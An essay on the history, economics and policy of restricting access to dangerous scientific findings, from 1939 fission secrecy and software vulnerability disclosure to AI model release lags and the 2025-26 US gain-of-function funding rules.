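*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American account of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. Weart, who drew on private papers and interviews, found more reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team needed to publish first to win money for work on nuclear power, and doubted that every laboratory would keep a pact that seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. The team also thought a bomb was many years away, and that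 manuscripts circulating in four countries would reach Germany anyway.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate was somewhat too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, the paper brought about official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

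Only two groups were doing this kind of experiment, and they reached the first result within weeks of each other. That suggests a rediscovery rate well above 0.5 a year, so Joliot's cooperation might have delayed the news by only a few months. Even that might have been enough, because war broke out in September and scientists in France, Britain and Germany voluntarily stopped publishing on fission.

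### The American review of 1940

American journals kept publishing fission research after the war began in Europe. In February 1940 Szilard withheld one of his own papers and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they had not yet established reputations. The government's uranium committee did very little. In April an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists organise whatever censorship they thought necessary.

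Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, did so in June. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council and, on his own initiative, wrote to journal editors to propose a voluntary review. Editors would send him papers on fission before publication. His committee would release the harmless ones and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the review covered all American fission research, without government participation.

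Breit had advantages that Szilard had lacked. He spoke for an established institution. A letter in the *Physical Review* had just alarmed fission researchers, and its two authors hadn't noticed that their result was relevant to nuclear weapons. Above all, the German army was defeating France. Ernest Lawrence, who ran a leading laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier.

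The review shows that researchers can set up restricted access quickly when nearly all of them see the danger. It took a world war for that many to see it, so the review gives less reason to expect the same in ordinary times.

### Did the graphite secret hold back Germany?

One of the withheld results concerned graphite. The kind of reactor physicists were planning needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, measurements by Anderson and Fermi suggested that carbon would work, so physicists might be able to use graphite, a form of carbon, instead of heavy water, which was extremely scarce. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had thought secrecy hopeless a year earlier, then asked Fermi to keep it secret, and he did.

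In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, measured graphite's neutron absorption himself and concluded that it was too high. The German project turned to heavy water and never had enough. Weart suggests that if the Americans had published their own measurement, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

Historians disagree about what Bothe got wrong. *Piles of piles* (2020) follows the usual account, in which his error led the Germans to drop graphite as a moderator. *The Beginning of the Nuclear Age* (2020) quotes the physicist Rudolf Peierls, who thought that Bothe had measured correctly but that his graphite contained impurities too slight to detect chemically. Either way, the American figure could have alerted the Germans to a problem.

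But the Germans may have been unable to fix it. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that German graphite really was impractical. It contained more boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, than any graphite that Fermi's team considered. American manufacturers could make graphite from an unusually pure petroleum coke. Germany had stopped receiving American coke in January 1940, and its steelmakers were desperate for coke of any kind.

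Park and colleagues also show how much the Germans worked out for themselves. In 1939, Werner Heisenberg predicted the same absorption value for pure carbon that Anderson and Fermi measured a few months later. Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist in Göttingen, reported the boron impurities in April 1941. In its February 1942 review, the army acknowledged small boron impurities but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

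Their paper is about graphite, not secrecy, but if they are right, publication would mainly have confirmed a German prediction. That might have persuaded somebody to look harder for a purer material in 1940, but the search would probably have failed because so little good coke was available. Secrecy may have deprived Germany of a useful hint, but there is little evidence that it prevented Germany from building a reactor.

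### When silence gives the secret away

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover a new form of radioactive decay, was serving in the Red Army in 1942 when he obtained some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He correctly concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a nuclear weapon, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

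Soviet officials had better evidence than Flyorov did. Soviet intelligence had obtained the Maud Report, in which a British scientific committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, almost certainly from the Soviet agent John Cairncross. According to a 1995 article in The New York Review of Books, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, it is unclear whether Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. In *Bomb geographies*, Högselius and Klüppelberg also credit intelligence reports with arousing the Kremlin's interest. Leaks therefore probably did more than silence to start the Soviet project. They also did more to help it along, because Flyorov could infer from missing papers that a project existed, but not how to build a bomb.

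How much an outsider can infer when a rival stops publishing depends on what else could explain the silence. Suppose the outsider sees a 10% chance that the rival has a secret project, and a 90% chance that such a project would stop publications. If publications would stop only 5% of the time without such a project, the silence should raise the outsider's estimate that the project exists to 67%. If they would stop half the time for some ordinary reason, the estimate should rise to only 17%.

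In 1942, Flyorov inferred from the absence of American papers on fission that the research had become secret. That inference was less secure than it looks in hindsight. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists were doing other war work, and Flyorov could have supposed that the Americans had done the same.

Szilard had made a similar guess three years earlier. In January 1939 a secretary at Columbia mistakenly opened a telegram from Paris saying that Joliot's experiments were secret. Szilard took this to mean that Joliot was working on fission, and then sent him his letter. Joliot did begin fission experiments around then, but Weart found that he had not started them when the telegram's addressee left Paris. Szilard may therefore have reached the right conclusion from a message about something else.

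Researchers can make a restriction less noticeable by starting it before papers on the subject appear regularly. They can also keep publishing harmless papers. Breit's committee released some, but evidently too few to deceive Flyorov.

Open disapproval can also attract attention. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva protocols' rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and then developed its own. American concern about bioterrorism prompted Al-Qaeda to start a biological programme.

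In the duration model, a signal like this raises ρ. Suppose a laboratory cuts its insiders from 200 to 20, and the sudden secrecy provokes enough curiosity to raise ρ from 0.05 to 0.25. The expected life of the restriction falls from 4 years to 3.7, even though 180 fewer people have access to the finding.

### How long do AI restrictions last?

A company that keeps an AI model on its own servers can recover from some leaks, such as a shared password or the access that outsiders reportedly gained to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. If someone stole a copy of the model, the loss would be permanent. For permanent leaks, N is the number of people who could copy the model, which should be far smaller than the number who can use it.

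Rediscovery is harder to reverse. Once another developer has trained a comparable model and published it for anyone to download, nobody can withdraw it. The lag between the best restricted models and the best open ones therefore roughly limits how long a restriction can keep a capability from the public. For example, other researchers caught up with GPT-2 within nine months.

If rediscovery happens at a constant rate and a restriction has an expected life of one year, it has a 22% chance of failing in its first three months. If open models instead reliably arrive a year later, the first three months are fairly safe, and defenders have a rough deadline for finishing their repairs. For a restriction on cyber capabilities, defenders need to know the lag on cyber tasks, because an average over many kinds of test could be badly wrong for those tasks. An announcement may also shorten the lag. When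 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, for example, it told every competitor that a model could reach that level.

AI systems that do research could also shorten the life of other restrictions, including those on findings unrelated to AI. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that the cost of producing a new hypothesis is approaching zero, while physical tests remain slow and expensive. Suppose that ten outside groups each have a 0.5% chance of reaching a finding in a given year. The rediscovery rate is then about 0.05 per year. If AI tools increase the number of such groups to 100, the rate rises to 0.5, and the expected life of a restriction with 20 insiders falls from 14 years to 1.9.

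The rate could also keep rising. If it stays at 0.05, a restriction with 20 insiders has an even chance of surviving for ten years. If it starts at 0.05 and doubles every year, the restriction has an even chance of surviving for only a little over three years. A gatekeeper who estimates the rate once, when the restriction begins, may expect the restriction to last much longer than it will.

The effect should be strongest where a computer can check the answer, as with a software flaw or a faster way to train a model. A new drug or material still needs laboratory work, because simulations often approximate physical processes only crudely and so can only partly replace experiments. Despite better computational design, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug has roughly doubled every nine years. A restriction on experimental measurements may therefore last longer than a restriction on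 an idea that an AI system could propose and test in an afternoon.

But experiments can also become cheap. The cost of sequencing a human genome, for example, has fallen by several orders of magnitude. If a restriction depends on an experiment being difficult, the gatekeeper has to keep checking how difficult it still is.

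## What is lost when a finding is withheld?

While a restriction lasts, it also keeps the finding from people who would have used it well. Some would have built defences against the harm the gatekeeper fears. Others would have made unexpected discoveries, or noticed that the finding was wrong. These losses are harder to see than a leak, because people rarely complain about a result they don't know exists.

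### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to compare how much a publication helps attackers and defenders. Scholars of international relations use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy attacking is compared with defending, usually with a particular weapon such as the machine gun. The paper applies the term to a piece of knowledge.

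Publication makes little difference to attackers who would have discovered the finding alone or heard it from other attackers, or to those who can't understand it or lack the means to use it. It most helps attackers in a so-called "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply the finding but not to discover it.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to misuse a finding. Fifty could discover it themselves, 150 could use it if they read the paper, and 800 could do nothing with it. Publishing the paper helps the 150. Also releasing a simple tool that 500 of the 800 can operate raises the number helped to 650.

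The same two questions apply to defenders, namely whether they already have the knowledge and whether they can use it. It also matters whether a good defence exists and whether it can spread to everyone who needs it. A paper may contain an idea for the defence, or only a warning. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knew about this one. If a technology has a single obvious misuse, defenders have probably thought of it.

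Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude a common argument for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. They want researchers to ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise ten laboratories could each publish on the grounds that the other nine would. The question suits a field that can agree on a rule and keep to it. In a field that can't, a laboratory that withholds a result its rivals are about to publish gives up the benefits of publishing and gains hardly any security.

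Their comparison of fields turns mostly on the last two questions about defenders:

| Dangerous finding | Is there a good defence? | How does the defence spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| A weakness in master-key locks | Only replacing the master-key system | Building by building |
| How to make a pathogen | A vaccine or treatment for some, nothing for others | Slowly, through health services |
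| How to enrich uranium | No adequate defence against the bomb | There is little to spread |

In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. He wrote that there was no simple and completely effective remedy short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. In computer security, publishing a flaw normally leads to a repair, but the locksmiths knew that old locks stay in use for a long time.

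Defenders gain almost nothing from the details of nuclear research, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone design a better shelter. Publishing enrichment research in the 1960s would have made it easier for India and Pakistan to destroy each other's cities without helping either country protect its own. Shevlane and Dafoe note, however, that the fear of retaliation can also deter attacks.

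### Why software may be a poor guide to AI

Both sides of the argument over GPT-2 borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", another name for coordinated disclosure. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, compared OpenAI's delay of several months with the roughly one month he thought common for software flaws. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous, but when his team published one, he argued that researchers needed access to them because the models were dangerous.

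Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that these arguments carry over to AI, because AI often imitates people and so exploits human habits rather than flaws in code. In 2019, for example, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can remove with an update and few people would want to lose. Warning the public about machine-written text has a similar drawback, since readers who learn to distrust false articles may also distrust true ones.

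Automatic detection is an imperfect defense against machine-generated articles and voices. In 2019 a team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generated fake news articles, partly to learn how to detect them. When the team used its detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect, unless the team retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same filtering. Even a perfect detector for artificial voices would have to monitor everyone's calls.

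Defenders may also need the publication less than attackers do. Facebook, for instance, employs many AI researchers, who could probably discover a new way of misusing its platform on their own. A government running a propaganda campaign may have good researchers too, but smaller groups do not. Many people who could rebuild a model from a paper could never have come up with the idea themselves.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They count only effects on security, so a publication that helps attackers more than defenders may still be worth it for its medical or economic benefits.

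Later work has taken up both sides. In 2023 Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that the software analogy is weak for very capable models that anyone can download, because their developers cannot make users install a safety fix. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found too little research to determine how much such models add to the danger from existing tools such as web search.

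More recent cases suggest that what an attack exploits matters more than whether the attacker uses AI. The AI-designed proteins of 2025 got past DNA-screening software, but suppliers could patch it before the study appeared. Anthropic's Mythos models found mostly ordinary software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe's pessimism about AI therefore fits voice cloning much better than these two cases. Their own framework predicts this difference because it focuses on the defence rather than the attacker's tool.

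### What publication does to repairs and attacks

Software offers the most direct evidence on the two effects, because people discover thousands of flaws every year and researchers can date both the repairs and the attacks.

Publishing a software flaw speeds up its repair. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that a company with an unrepaired flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment when the flaw was public as when it was still secret. Raising a company's chance of finishing a patch from 1% to 2.5% a day, for example, would cut its users' average wait from 100 days to 40. Flaws were not published at random, so part of the difference may come from which ones people chose to publish.

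Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots (computers set up to attract attackers) to compare attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and flaws with a published patch. The patched flaws drew the most attacks on average. Attacks fell when a company patched a flaw that was already public, but spiked and then declined when it patched one that had been secret. A likely reason is that attackers can study a patch to find the flaw before many users have installed it. Withholding the description of a flaw therefore achieves less once the patch is out.

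*Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) studied something close to restricted access. Two services, iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative, paid researchers for software flaws and told the software's maker and their own subscribers before the public learned of them. The study compared these flaws with others reported through unpaid channels, using 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 produced by security systems at 960 clients of one company.

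Attackers exploited 153 of the 1,252 flaws with full data. The paid channel made no clear difference to whether they ever exploited a flaw. It seemed to cut the risk of exploitation in the first week after publication by about three-quarters, but attackers exploited only 39 flaws that early, and the result passed only a lenient statistical test. Flaws from the paid channel also set off just over a quarter fewer alerts. These benefits are modest, and the paid services handled somewhat different kinds of flaws, which the team could only partly adjust for.

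Security systems recognise an attack by its signature, a pattern in the data. Ransbotham and colleagues also found that the rate of exploitation was more than twice as high when a signature was available at the time a flaw became public. They took this as some evidence that attackers study signatures to learn how a flaw works. Another possible explanation is that security companies write signatures first for the flaws they most expect attackers to use.

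*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full disclosure of a security flaw, in which the discoverer tells everyone at once, with limited disclosure, in which the discoverer first tells only those who can fix the flaw or protect against it. After full disclosure, attacks began sooner and reached more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

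The total stayed the same because the attacks also stopped sooner. In *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?*, a summary for the LSE business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster too, so attackers gave up and turned to other flaws. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

The harm may differ even though the totals are equal. An attack in the first days is more likely to hit an unprepared target, and full disclosure spreads attacks over more firms. Ransbotham and Mitra worry that weaker and poorer groups may suffer more from such choices. Their data can't be used to test this, because every firm in it had already installed a system to detect intruders.

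So withholding a software flaw for a while protects people mainly by changing when attackers strike.

### A restriction that ends by itself

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder of a software flaw usually sets a deadline. CERT/CC, a US centre that passes reports of flaws to software makers, has long used 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted 90 days and later added 30 more for users to install the patch if it arrived in time. When the deadline passes, the finder publishes whether or not the company has repaired the flaw.

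A disclosure deadline restricts publication of a software flaw until a set date and threatens the company with publication after it. The company has a reason to delay a repair because it pays the whole cost of the repair but only part of the cost of an attack on its users. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Arora, Telang and Xu, models this problem with a planner who acts in the public interest and chooses how long to protect the company from disclosure. In the model, the company usually releases its patch later than would be best for society, and the planner can shorten the protected period to speed up the release. A longer period does not always produce a better patch.

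A fixed deadline prevents a gatekeeper who is busy, overcautious or protecting a friend's reputation from keeping a finding secret indefinitely. Deadlines work for software because a patch can usually be ready in time.

AI systems found so many flaws in 2026, notably in Project Glasswing, that this arrangement is under strain. Suppose a volunteer can repair ten flaws a month in a program she maintains, and a model finds 100 in one day. After 90 days, about 70 are still unrepaired. If the finder publishes at the deadline, attackers receive descriptions of all of them at once.

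Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure had a larger effect on attacks in periods when people reported more flaws overall. They suggest that attackers may choose busy periods because security staff are then overstretched. Their data long predate the current surge in reports, but the mechanism seems likely to apply to it.

Giving her enough time to finish would require a ten-month deadline, but other people with AI systems could find the same flaws in the meantime. If outsiders rediscover each flaw at a rate of 0.5 a year, they have a 12% chance of finding any given one within 90 days and a 34% chance within ten months. AI is therefore a reason both to lengthen the deadline and to shorten it. The finder can ease this conflict by reporting the worst flaws first and by sending a tested repair with each report, which reduces the work left to do.

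Patches can also reveal flaws to attackers. If a patch for a secret flaw already caused a spike in attacks in 2006, a model that can find the flaw by reading the patch should make that spike come sooner. Users who take a month to install updates will be less safe than they used to be, even if every company meets its deadline.

### Patents, mice and genes

Software studies measure attacks and repairs, but not the research that never happens because people didn't have access to a finding. Economists have looked for that loss in cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the science was.

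During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies what happened to the firms and their inventions. An earlier version, *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019), explains that an order stopped examination of the patent application and barred the inventor from describing the invention to others or applying abroad. Most orders covered inventions in fields important to the war, such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The office cancelled nearly all the orders together when the war ended.

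The policy appears to have kept the technology out of public view, as intended. It also led firms that received many orders to move their patenting into other fields, and some stopped patenting for a time. Gross found this especially among firms outside the wartime research effort. The shift lasted until at least 1960, some 15 years after the orders ended. Later patents were less likely to cite the patents of firms whose inventions had stayed secret for long periods, a sign that fewer inventors built on that work. Inventors also had to wait to sell their inventions.

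The lasting shift matters for any restriction with an end date. A gatekeeper who counts only the years of secrecy may underestimate the lost research, because a firm that has lost control of one invention may avoid the whole field even after the order is lifted. Some of the effect may be specific to patents, since an inventor who couldn't get one lost the right to charge for the invention. A scientist who gives a hazardous paper to a repository loses less, particularly if colleagues can still see that the paper exists and cite it.

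Fiona Murray and colleagues studied the opposite change, in which access was opened. DuPont held rights over certain genetically engineered mice and a technique for making others, and its terms restricted what academics could do with them. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health reached agreements with DuPont that made these mice much easier for academics to use. Murray's team compared citations of papers introducing the affected mice with citations of papers on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements. Research that built on the affected mice increased significantly, and much of the increase came from new lines of work.

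A gatekeeper who asks applicants for their purpose can estimate how many known projects a refusal would stop. But some people would have thought of an unexpected use only after reading the paper. They never apply because they have no project to describe, so the gatekeeper can't count them.

The economist Heidi Williams compared human genes sequenced first by Celera, a private company, with genes that were public from the start. Celera sold access to its data and restricted how users could share it. The restrictions on each gene lasted two years at most, until the public Human Genome Project sequenced the same gene and released the result. Celera's restrictions reduced later scientific research and product development by around 20 to 30%, and the shortfall did not disappear as soon as the genes became public.

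In a later paper, Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that patents on human genes had no important effect on follow-on research. A patent gives its owner legal rights, but anyone can read the sequence in it. Celera's contracts controlled the data itself, so they resemble restricted access more closely than patents do.

None of these studies concerned findings that were withheld because many people could misuse them, except perhaps some of the wartime inventions. When a dangerous finding is withheld, some of the research lost is research the gatekeeper wanted to prevent. A 25% fall in work on an ordinary gene is almost all loss, but the same fall in work on making a virus spread more easily might be welcome. The figures therefore don't directly measure the harm of withholding dangerous findings, but they do show that fairly mild restrictions, with access still available to people who paid or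 signed, reduced honest research a good deal.

### The botulinum toxin of 2013

In 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin because they thought nobody could treat its effects. Botulinum toxin, which some bacteria produce, paralyses muscles and can kill by stopping a patient's breathing. Doctors treat it with antitoxin, and each of the seven known types of toxin needs a matching antitoxin. The researchers, at California's public health department, had found what looked like an eighth type in a sample from a sick baby. In their tests on mice, none of the existing antitoxins neutralised it.

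They published their results in October 2013 but withheld the sequence, intending to release it when a treatment was available. Readers learned that the toxin existed, that it was apparently new and that the standard treatment had failed, but they could not compare its sequence with those of the known types.

In June 2015 a team led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid, with parts resembling two known types. The team also found that existing antitoxin against type A, already part of the standard treatment, neutralised it completely. The danger that had justified the restriction did not exist, at least not in the form the first team feared.

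Withholding the sequence may have delayed this discovery. The resemblance to type A would have given outside experts a reason to doubt the first tests and repeat them, and the mistaken belief lasted for the 20 months between the two reports. But to show that an antitoxin worked, a laboratory also needed the bacteria or the toxin and permission to handle them, which leaving the sequence out of a paper did not affect. A draft genome of the strain was public by the end of 2014, about six months before the CDC team's paper appeared, but publication dates don't show when that team obtained the bacteria or first saw its result. It is therefore unclear how much of the 20 months the restriction caused.

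The practical harm was probably small, since doctors knew of only one patient. If the toxin had been making many people ill, 20 months of believing that the standard treatment was useless could have led to deaths.

### When nobody can check the danger

The California team published its reason for withholding the sequence, so other scientists knew which claim to test. But often the reason is kept secret too. Anyone who wants to argue that a finding is harmless then has to get access to it from the people who have already decided it is dangerous.

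A small group is less likely to leak, but also less likely to notice its own mistakes. If each reader has a 2% chance of spotting an error in the reasoning behind a restriction, the chance that at least one of 200 readers spots it is 98%. With ten readers, it is 18%. The true figure for ten may be lower, because a gatekeeper tends to admit people with similar training and similar views about secrecy.

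Newcomers to a secretive field have trouble learning what they should keep secret. In biosecurity, experienced people disagree about which ideas are hazardous, and explaining why an idea is dangerous may spread it. A student who can't get an explanation has to copy the caution of those around her, and if she wants to avoid everyone's disapproval, she will copy the most cautious person she knows. The most worried member of the field then decides what everyone else may discuss, which is the reverse of the unilateralist's curse.

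She may also choose her work badly. Some topics, such as stockpiling protective equipment, have a reputation for being safe to talk about, and it is natural for a newcomer to settle on one of them. But she hasn't compared it with the alternatives, because that would require thinking in detail about the attacks each defence might stop. Her senior colleagues then hear their own opinions repeated by people who never saw the evidence, and may mistake this for independent agreement.

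Withholding findings also weakens the field's advice to governments. Suppose an adviser asks for powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. Eighty million respirators at $500 each would cost $40 billion, before storage, and they might need replacing after about five years. A finance ministry would reasonably ask which pathogen could get past cheaper masks and how likely an outbreak of it is. If the adviser answers that the details are too dangerous to share, officials would have to take the case for spending $40 billion on trust. If they refuse, they may be making a mistake that they have no way to detect.

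Some of this damage is avoidable. Experienced researchers can write down general rules about what not to post, with harmless or outdated examples, and name someone newcomers can ask in private. A moderated forum for vetted members would let more people argue about the details, although it would not help the finance ministry.

A gatekeeper can also admit a few critics to argue that the finding is not dangerous. If each of five critics has a one-in-five chance of finding a mistake, there is a 67% chance that at least one will find it. The extra risk of a leak would be small. In the earlier model of leaks and rediscovery, with 20 insiders and a rediscovery rate of 0.05 a year, adding five people shortens the expected life of the restriction from about 14 years to 13.

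## What can incentives do instead?

A community can change what its members gain or lose by producing and publishing a finding, instead of choosing who may read it. Scientists who publish first get most of the credit, and with it jobs, grants and prizes. If someone misuses the result, strangers suffer most of the harm. A corrective response tries to make scientists' own gains and losses better reflect that harm.

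### Two laboratories in a race

Suppose two laboratories have made the same dangerous finding, and a defence against it will be ready in a year. Each can publish now or wait for the defence. Credit for the finding is worth ten points. The first to publish gets all ten, and the two split them if they publish together. If either publishes before the defence is ready, the finding will be misused. Each laboratory then loses three points through guilt and bad publicity, and the harm to everyone else is far greater.

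| | B waits | B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −3, B gets 7 |
| **A publishes now** | A gets 7, B gets −3 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets seven points by publishing and five by waiting. If B publishes, A gets two points by publishing and loses three by waiting. Whatever B does, A does better by publishing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore publish and get two points each, although they would have gotten five each if both had waited.

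Caring more about the harm helps only if the laboratories trust each other. If each lost six points from misuse instead of three, neither would want to publish if the other waited. But a laboratory that expected its rival to publish would still publish, since the harm would happen anyway. Joliot's team was in roughly this position in 1939, when it doubted that every laboratory would keep Szilard's pact.

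Penalties have the same weakness unless they are large. With the original figures, a three-point penalty for publishing early is enough if each laboratory trusts the other to wait. The penalty must exceed five points to make waiting the better choice whatever the other laboratory does.

Changing how credit is shared can achieve much of what restrictions would, without punishing anyone. If journals recorded when each laboratory had its result and split the credit evenly regardless of who published first, a laboratory that published alone would get two points instead of seven. It would then have no reason to publish while its rival held back. Szilard and Breit both offered physicists a version of this in return for delaying publication. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has offered a milder version, giving scientists six months to submit a result after a rival publishes the same one, though the policy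 was meant to make science more reliable rather than to improve security.

### Esvelt's case for early advice

Competition between scientists can do damage long before anyone publishes. Esvelt (2018) argues in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* that most scientists rationally hide their plans so that rivals cannot overtake them. They therefore get no advice from other experts until the experiment is over, which slows their research and makes them more likely to create an information hazard by accident.

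Esvelt's example is horsepox, a relative of smallpox. A Canadian team interested in vaccines assembled the virus from DNA bought commercially, and published its methods in 2018. The virus was harmless, and specialists already knew this was possible, but everyone else then learned the implications from news coverage. Esvelt complains that colleagues who knew of the plan could have suggested safer ways to get the same benefits, such as working with a virus that has no especially deadly relative, or reporting how well the vaccine worked without saying where the virus came from. He does not claim that the risks outweighed the benefits.

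He proposes that scientists in a few fields register their plans and have experts review them before the experiments begin. The reviewers would give advice but not forbid experiments. For gene drives, which spread an engineered change through a wild population, anyone could read the plans and comment, because the technology could alter environments that many people share. For work on building viruses that infect mammals, a plan might itself be hazardous, so only reviewers without conflicts of interest would see it. That version also restricts access, though to an idea rather than a result.

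The early trial took place in Esvelt's own field. He and his colleagues consulted experts from several disciplines before describing a new kind of gene drive in 2014. The experts agreed that the drive would be hard to misuse, since it spreads slowly, is easy to detect and can be overwritten by a later drive. This was one group in a field that Esvelt himself calls comparatively low-risk, so it provides little evidence about whether virologists would show their plans to potential rivals.

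Better advice may not be enough of a reward for a scientist who fears that someone else will publish first. Some journals, especially in psychology, offer a firmer reward by accepting a study based on its plan and promising to publish it whatever the results. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) recommends a related practice for AI, in which researchers would publish their expected results and likely social effects before starting. Combining a promise of publication with a hazard review is still mostly a proposal.

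### Who each incentive reaches

| Instrument | Whom it reaches | What someone has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | Grant holders and their employers | A project that breaks the rules |
| Legal liability | People and institutions with something to lose in court | Who caused the harm, or who made a false statement |
| Codes and professional sanctions | Scientists who need their colleagues' good opinion | A breach of the code |
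| Impact statements | Authors who submit to a conference | Whether the author gave the question serious thought |
| Bounties and prizes | Anyone with the right skills | Very little, because claimants come forward with proof |

### Funding conditions and the US order of 2025

The largest current attempt to use funding conditions began on 5 May 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It ordered a suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. The term covers experiments that make a pathogen more harmful, help it spread or weaken protection against it, if the consequences for society could be serious.

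It also ordered agencies to write penalties into every life-science grant and contract. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may treat a grant holder's violation as a violation by the employer, which gives universities a strong reason to watch their staff.

The order came one day before an earlier policy was due to take effect, and institutions had already prepared for that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function work. In June it gave institutions until the end of the month to search their portfolios and report what qualified (Elliott, 2025).

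The replacement policy was due within 120 days. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadline had passed without a new policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, called the delay very disappointing.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), released in July, more than ten months late, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Projects that might become such research are allowed only after an independent body has reviewed them. Before applying for any federal life-science grant, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project falls into either category. If funded work later looks like it may meet the definition, she must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

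Detection thus depends heavily on the scientist, an arrangement that Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, approves of in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*. The scientist usually knows the work best, but she also has the most to lose by flagging it, since a review may take 90 days and end in refusal. Agencies check the statements of applicants they are considering, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the statements that report no problem. If an audit always exposed a false statement, and nothing else did, the chance of exposure would be at most one in four, and five years without funding would amount to an expected penalty of at most 15 months. If auditors recognised only half the false statements they checked, that maximum would fall to seven and a half months.

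Honest scientists may face the opposite pressure. The penalties can also apply to someone who fails to recognise that her work has become dangerous, and the definitions leave room for disagreement. A lawyers' summary, Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, points out that a project is banned if it carries a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but reviewed if it merely has the potential for one. A cautious virologist might move to another subject, as Pettit feared conscientious people would when penalties are harsh.

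Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long called for tighter rules, worries that the policy is worded so that agencies could implement it too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, is more critical. It told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease.

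The policy applies only to those who seek federal money. Universities that receive it must report relevant work they do with private funds, but a company that takes none is only encouraged to follow similar procedures. The government acknowledges that stopping such work would require a new law. Purely computational research is also exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The policy covers experiments in much more detail than publication. It lists information hazards among the possible harms, but journals are only asked to consider extra review.

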